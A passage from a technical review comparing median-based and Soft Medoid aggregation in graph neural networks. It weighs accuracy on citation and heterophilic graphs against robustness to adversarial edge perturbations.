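| Cora | +0.40 | – | +0.59 |
| Cora-ML | +0.10 | −2.1 | – |
| Citeseer | +1.18 | +2.2 | +1.71 |
| Pubmed | +0.30 | – | +0.69 |

The gain on Citeseer now looks real, since it appears in all three studies despite their different designs. In the study by Geisler and colleagues, the network using the median has the highest accuracy on that graph, at 72.5%. Citeseer is less homophilous than Cora and Pubmed, so a larger share of its links are misleading and a median should help more. This explanation fits the results, but three graphs are too few to confirm it.

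(The table of datasets in Zhu and Lan gives Citeseer 2,277 nodes and 62,742 edges, exactly the figures for another of their graphs, chameleon. This is probably a copying error, because the other entries for Citeseer, such as its six classes and 3,703 word features, are correct. The accuracies are also in a plausible range for Citeseer.)

Cora-ML is the only citation graph on which accuracy clearly fell, from 82.5% with plain diffusion to 80.4% with the median. The difference is well outside the reported errors. The paper's main text gives slightly different figures, 83.5% and 80.1%, which would make the loss 3.4 points. Chen and colleagues, who used no diffusion and about twice as many labels, found no loss on the same graph. Diffusion may explain part of the loss, because it gives each node up to 64 inputs, which puts the median's efficiency near its minimum, and many of those inputs come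 from several hops away. But the median raised accuracy on Citeseer with diffusion too, so diffusion can't be the whole reason.

### The Soft Medoid's temperature

A median is either present or absent, but the Soft Medoid has a temperature $T$ that moves it gradually from the weighted mean towards the Medoid. This makes the cost of robust aggregation easier to trace. Geisler and colleagues report these accuracies in percent, all with diffusion:

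| Aggregation | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 82.5 | 70.3 | 76.4 |
| Soft Medoid, $T=1$ | 81.9 | 71.1 | 76.1 |
| Soft Medoid, $T=0.5$ | 79.6 | 70.9 | 75.1 |
| Soft Medoid, $T=0.2$ | 76.8 | 70.5 | 72.9 |
| Medoid | 74.2 | 67.3 | – |

On Cora-ML, accuracy drops by 0.6 points at $T=1$, by 5.7 points at $T=0.2$, and by 8.3 points with the Medoid itself. On Pubmed, it drops by up to 3.5 points, though the errors are about as large as the drop. On Citeseer, accuracy hardly changes until the aggregation keeps only one input.

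The Medoid loses far more accuracy than the coordinate-wise median on both graphs with available figures. Keeping a single input discards most of the averaging that makes neighbours useful.

### Graphs whose neighbours differ in class

All the graphs so far are homophilous, so the majority of a node's neighbours usually points to the right class. Zhu and Lan also tested graphs where this is not so. They tuned every network on the same splits of the data and ran each five times. MedianGCN ran out of memory on one graph, "questions", which leaves twelve. It beat the GCN on eight of them and lost on four. These are the nine that are not citation graphs, with accuracies in percent:

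| Graph | Links within a class | GCN | MedianGCN | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| minesweeper | 68% | 66.3 ± 8.5 | 77.7 ± 0.4 | +11.4 |
| roman-empire | 5% | 68.2 ± 0.3 | 78.6 ± 0.4 | +10.4 |
| cornell | 30% | 66.0 ± 2.2 | 74.6 ± 2.2 | +8.6 |
| amazon-ratings | 38% | 49.2 ± 0.8 | 52.5 ± 0.4 | +3.3 |
| texas | 11% | 78.9 ± 2.0 | 81.1 ± 4.5 | +2.2 |
| film | 22% | 35.0 ± 0.8 | 34.9 ± 1.2 | −0.1 |
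| wisconsin | 21% | 86.3 ± 2.5 | 84.7 ± 3.8 | −1.6 |
| chameleon | 23% | 63.8 ± 1.5 | 60.6 ± 2.0 | −3.2 |
| squirrel | 22% | 51.4 ± 1.1 | 44.0 ± 0.7 | −7.4 |

(The figures for minesweeper are areas under the ROC curve, on a scale where random guessing scores 50.)

The changes are far larger than on the citation graphs, with gains on some graphs and losses on others. Several of them deserve little weight. Cornell and texas each have 183 nodes, about 37 of them in the test set, so the 8.6-point gain on cornell comes from about three nodes. On texas and wisconsin the difference is less than one node. On minesweeper the GCN's score varied so much between runs that some runs probably failed to train properly, which may explain part of the gain.

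The gains on roman-empire and amazon-ratings and the loss on squirrel are much larger than the variation between runs. The loss on chameleon is less certain.

### Where the gains come from

The gain on roman-empire is very unlikely to come from ignoring misleading neighbours. Only 5% of its links join nodes of the same class, so neighbours usually belong to other classes, and there is no reliable majority for a median to reflect.

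Other networks in the same study suggest a different explanation. GMGCN and the expectile network also replace the weighted mean with a nonlinear aggregation, but neither uses a median. Their changes from the GCN resemble MedianGCN's:

| Graph | MedianGCN | GMGCN | Expectile network |
|---|---|---|---|
| minesweeper | +11.4 | +22.1 | +25.2 |
| roman-empire | +10.4 | +10.5 | +11.3 |
| amazon-ratings | +3.3 | +4.5 | +4.2 |
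| chameleon | −3.2 | −4.2 | −0.2 |
| squirrel | −7.4 | −9.1 | −5.4 |

All three networks gain accuracy on the first three graphs and lose it on the last two. The gains therefore seem to come mainly from nonlinear aggregation, or from something else these networks share, and to have little to do with a high breakdown point. Ruiz and colleagues originally put medians into GNNs to make the networks more expressive.

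### Where the losses come from

The chameleon and squirrel graphs have low homophily and high degree. Zhu and Lan list average degrees of 55 and 153 for them, but probably doubled the true values, since they count each Pubmed link twice in the same table. Even the halved values, about 28 and 76, would be far above the 4 or 5 of a citation graph.

The main problem is more likely to be the median's loss of proportions than its imprecision, since a median of 77 values is still about as precise as a mean of 49. When most of a node's neighbours belong to other classes, the mix of neighbours can identify the node's class. Suppose a certain type makes up 60% of the neighbours of nodes in one class and 90% in another. With 77 neighbours, a mean separates the two classes almost perfectly, but a median of one-hot inputs is 1 for that type in both classes, however many neighbours there are.

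The GCN's weights are another possible explanation. They preserve some information about a node's degree, and MedianGCN drops them. The nodes of both graphs are Wikipedia pages and the classes are levels of traffic, so the number of links could well help to predict the class. The expectile network's result supports this explanation, because the network can learn to compute a plain mean and starts training with one, yet it scored 5.4 points below the GCN on squirrel. The graph attention network's result is evidence against it. This network learns the weight of each neighbour and makes the weights add up to one. Its output carries no more information about degree than a plain mean does, yet it reached 54.7% on squirrel, three points above the GCN.

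The Soft Medoid has the same breakdown point as the median for large samples, but it gained 1.1 points over the GCN on squirrel and lost 27.1 on roman-empire, almost the reverse of the median's results. However, it scored 35.9 on "questions", well below random guessing, and Zhu and Lan do not list the temperature among the settings they tuned. A poor temperature could explain much of the loss. Still, these results give no sign that a high breakdown point reduces accuracy by a fixed amount. The effect depends on the graph and on how the aggregation reaches its breakdown point.

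On the eight graphs that Zhu and Lan class as heterophilic, MedianGCN had an average rank of 4.75 among nine networks, and the GCN had 4.80. These averages give almost no reason to prefer either network when the graph is unknown, but on a particular graph the accuracy of the two could differ by ten points.

### Is there a trade-off?

Robustness can be expected to reduce accuracy because the aggregation cannot distinguish false neighbours from genuine ones. If two false neighbours out of seven inputs can hardly move the aggregate, two genuine ones can hardly move it either. The aggregation therefore loses useful information carried by a minority of genuine neighbours, but it loses nothing when that minority is mostly noise.

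Mujkanovic and colleagues plotted clean accuracy against robustness for their seven defences and the GCN on Cora-ML, and found that the more accurate networks were also more robust. They contrast this with image recognition, where earlier work had found a trade-off between the two.

Their result is limited evidence about the median, since the Soft Median was the only robust aggregation they tested. The seven defences also work in very different ways, and a poorly designed defence can be both inaccurate and fragile. Accuracy and robustness could therefore be positively correlated across the defences even if making any one of them more robust reduces its accuracy.

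For attacks on the whole graph, Mujkanovic and colleagues score a network by the area between its accuracy curve and the MLP's accuracy, which also favours accurate networks. Suppose the MLP has 65% accuracy, and two networks start at 83% and 80% and lose accuracy at the same steady rate as the attack grows. They start 18 and 15 points above the MLP, so the two triangular areas are in the ratio $18^2:15^2$. The first network scores 44% higher, although each changed edge harms both equally. The researchers intended the score to penalise defences that give up accuracy to gain robustness. This is reasonable for ranking defences, but it makes the score poorly suited to testing whether defences do give up accuracy for robustness.

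Mujkanovic and colleagues also tuned each defence to be as robust as possible while keeping its clean accuracy constant, so their plot leaves out settings that sacrifice accuracy. But the tuning made defences more robust without lowering accuracy, so the original settings had not yet reached the point where improving one means giving up some of the other. They say that stronger defences might still show a trade-off.

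Within a single design, the trade-off is plain. These are accuracies on Cora-ML from Geisler and colleagues, under a projected gradient descent attack transferred from a GCN:

| Aggregation, with diffusion | No attack | 10% of edges changed | 25% of edges changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 82.5 | 72.5 | 62.4 |
| Soft Medoid, $T=1$ | 81.9 | 73.9 | 65.6 |
| Soft Medoid, $T=0.5$ | 79.6 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
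| Soft Medoid, $T=0.2$ | 76.8 | 75.5 | 71.9 |

The order in the first column is the reverse of the order in the other two. At $T=0.2$ the network loses 5.7 points on the clean graph and gains 9.5 when a quarter of the edges have changed. If those were the only two possibilities, it would be better only if the chance of an attack exceeded 37%.

That figure is rough, since the clean accuracies seem to come from separate runs. Under a weak attack that chooses its edges largely at random, the network with $T=0.2$ scored 78.7%, which is above its reported clean accuracy and only 2.4 points below the weighted mean. If the loss is taken as 2.4 points, the threshold falls to about 20%. Either way, the lowest temperature makes sense only for someone who expects heavy attacks fairly often. $T=1$ is much easier to justify, with a loss of 0.6 points and a gain of 3.2.

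Whether the median trades accuracy for robustness depends on the graph. On Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, it improved resistance to transferred attacks with no measurable loss of accuracy. On squirrel, it lost 7.4 points on the intact graph but ranked well above the GCN after Zhu and Lan added noise and damaged the edges. On amazon-ratings, it gained accuracy on the intact graph but ranked below the GCN after these changes.
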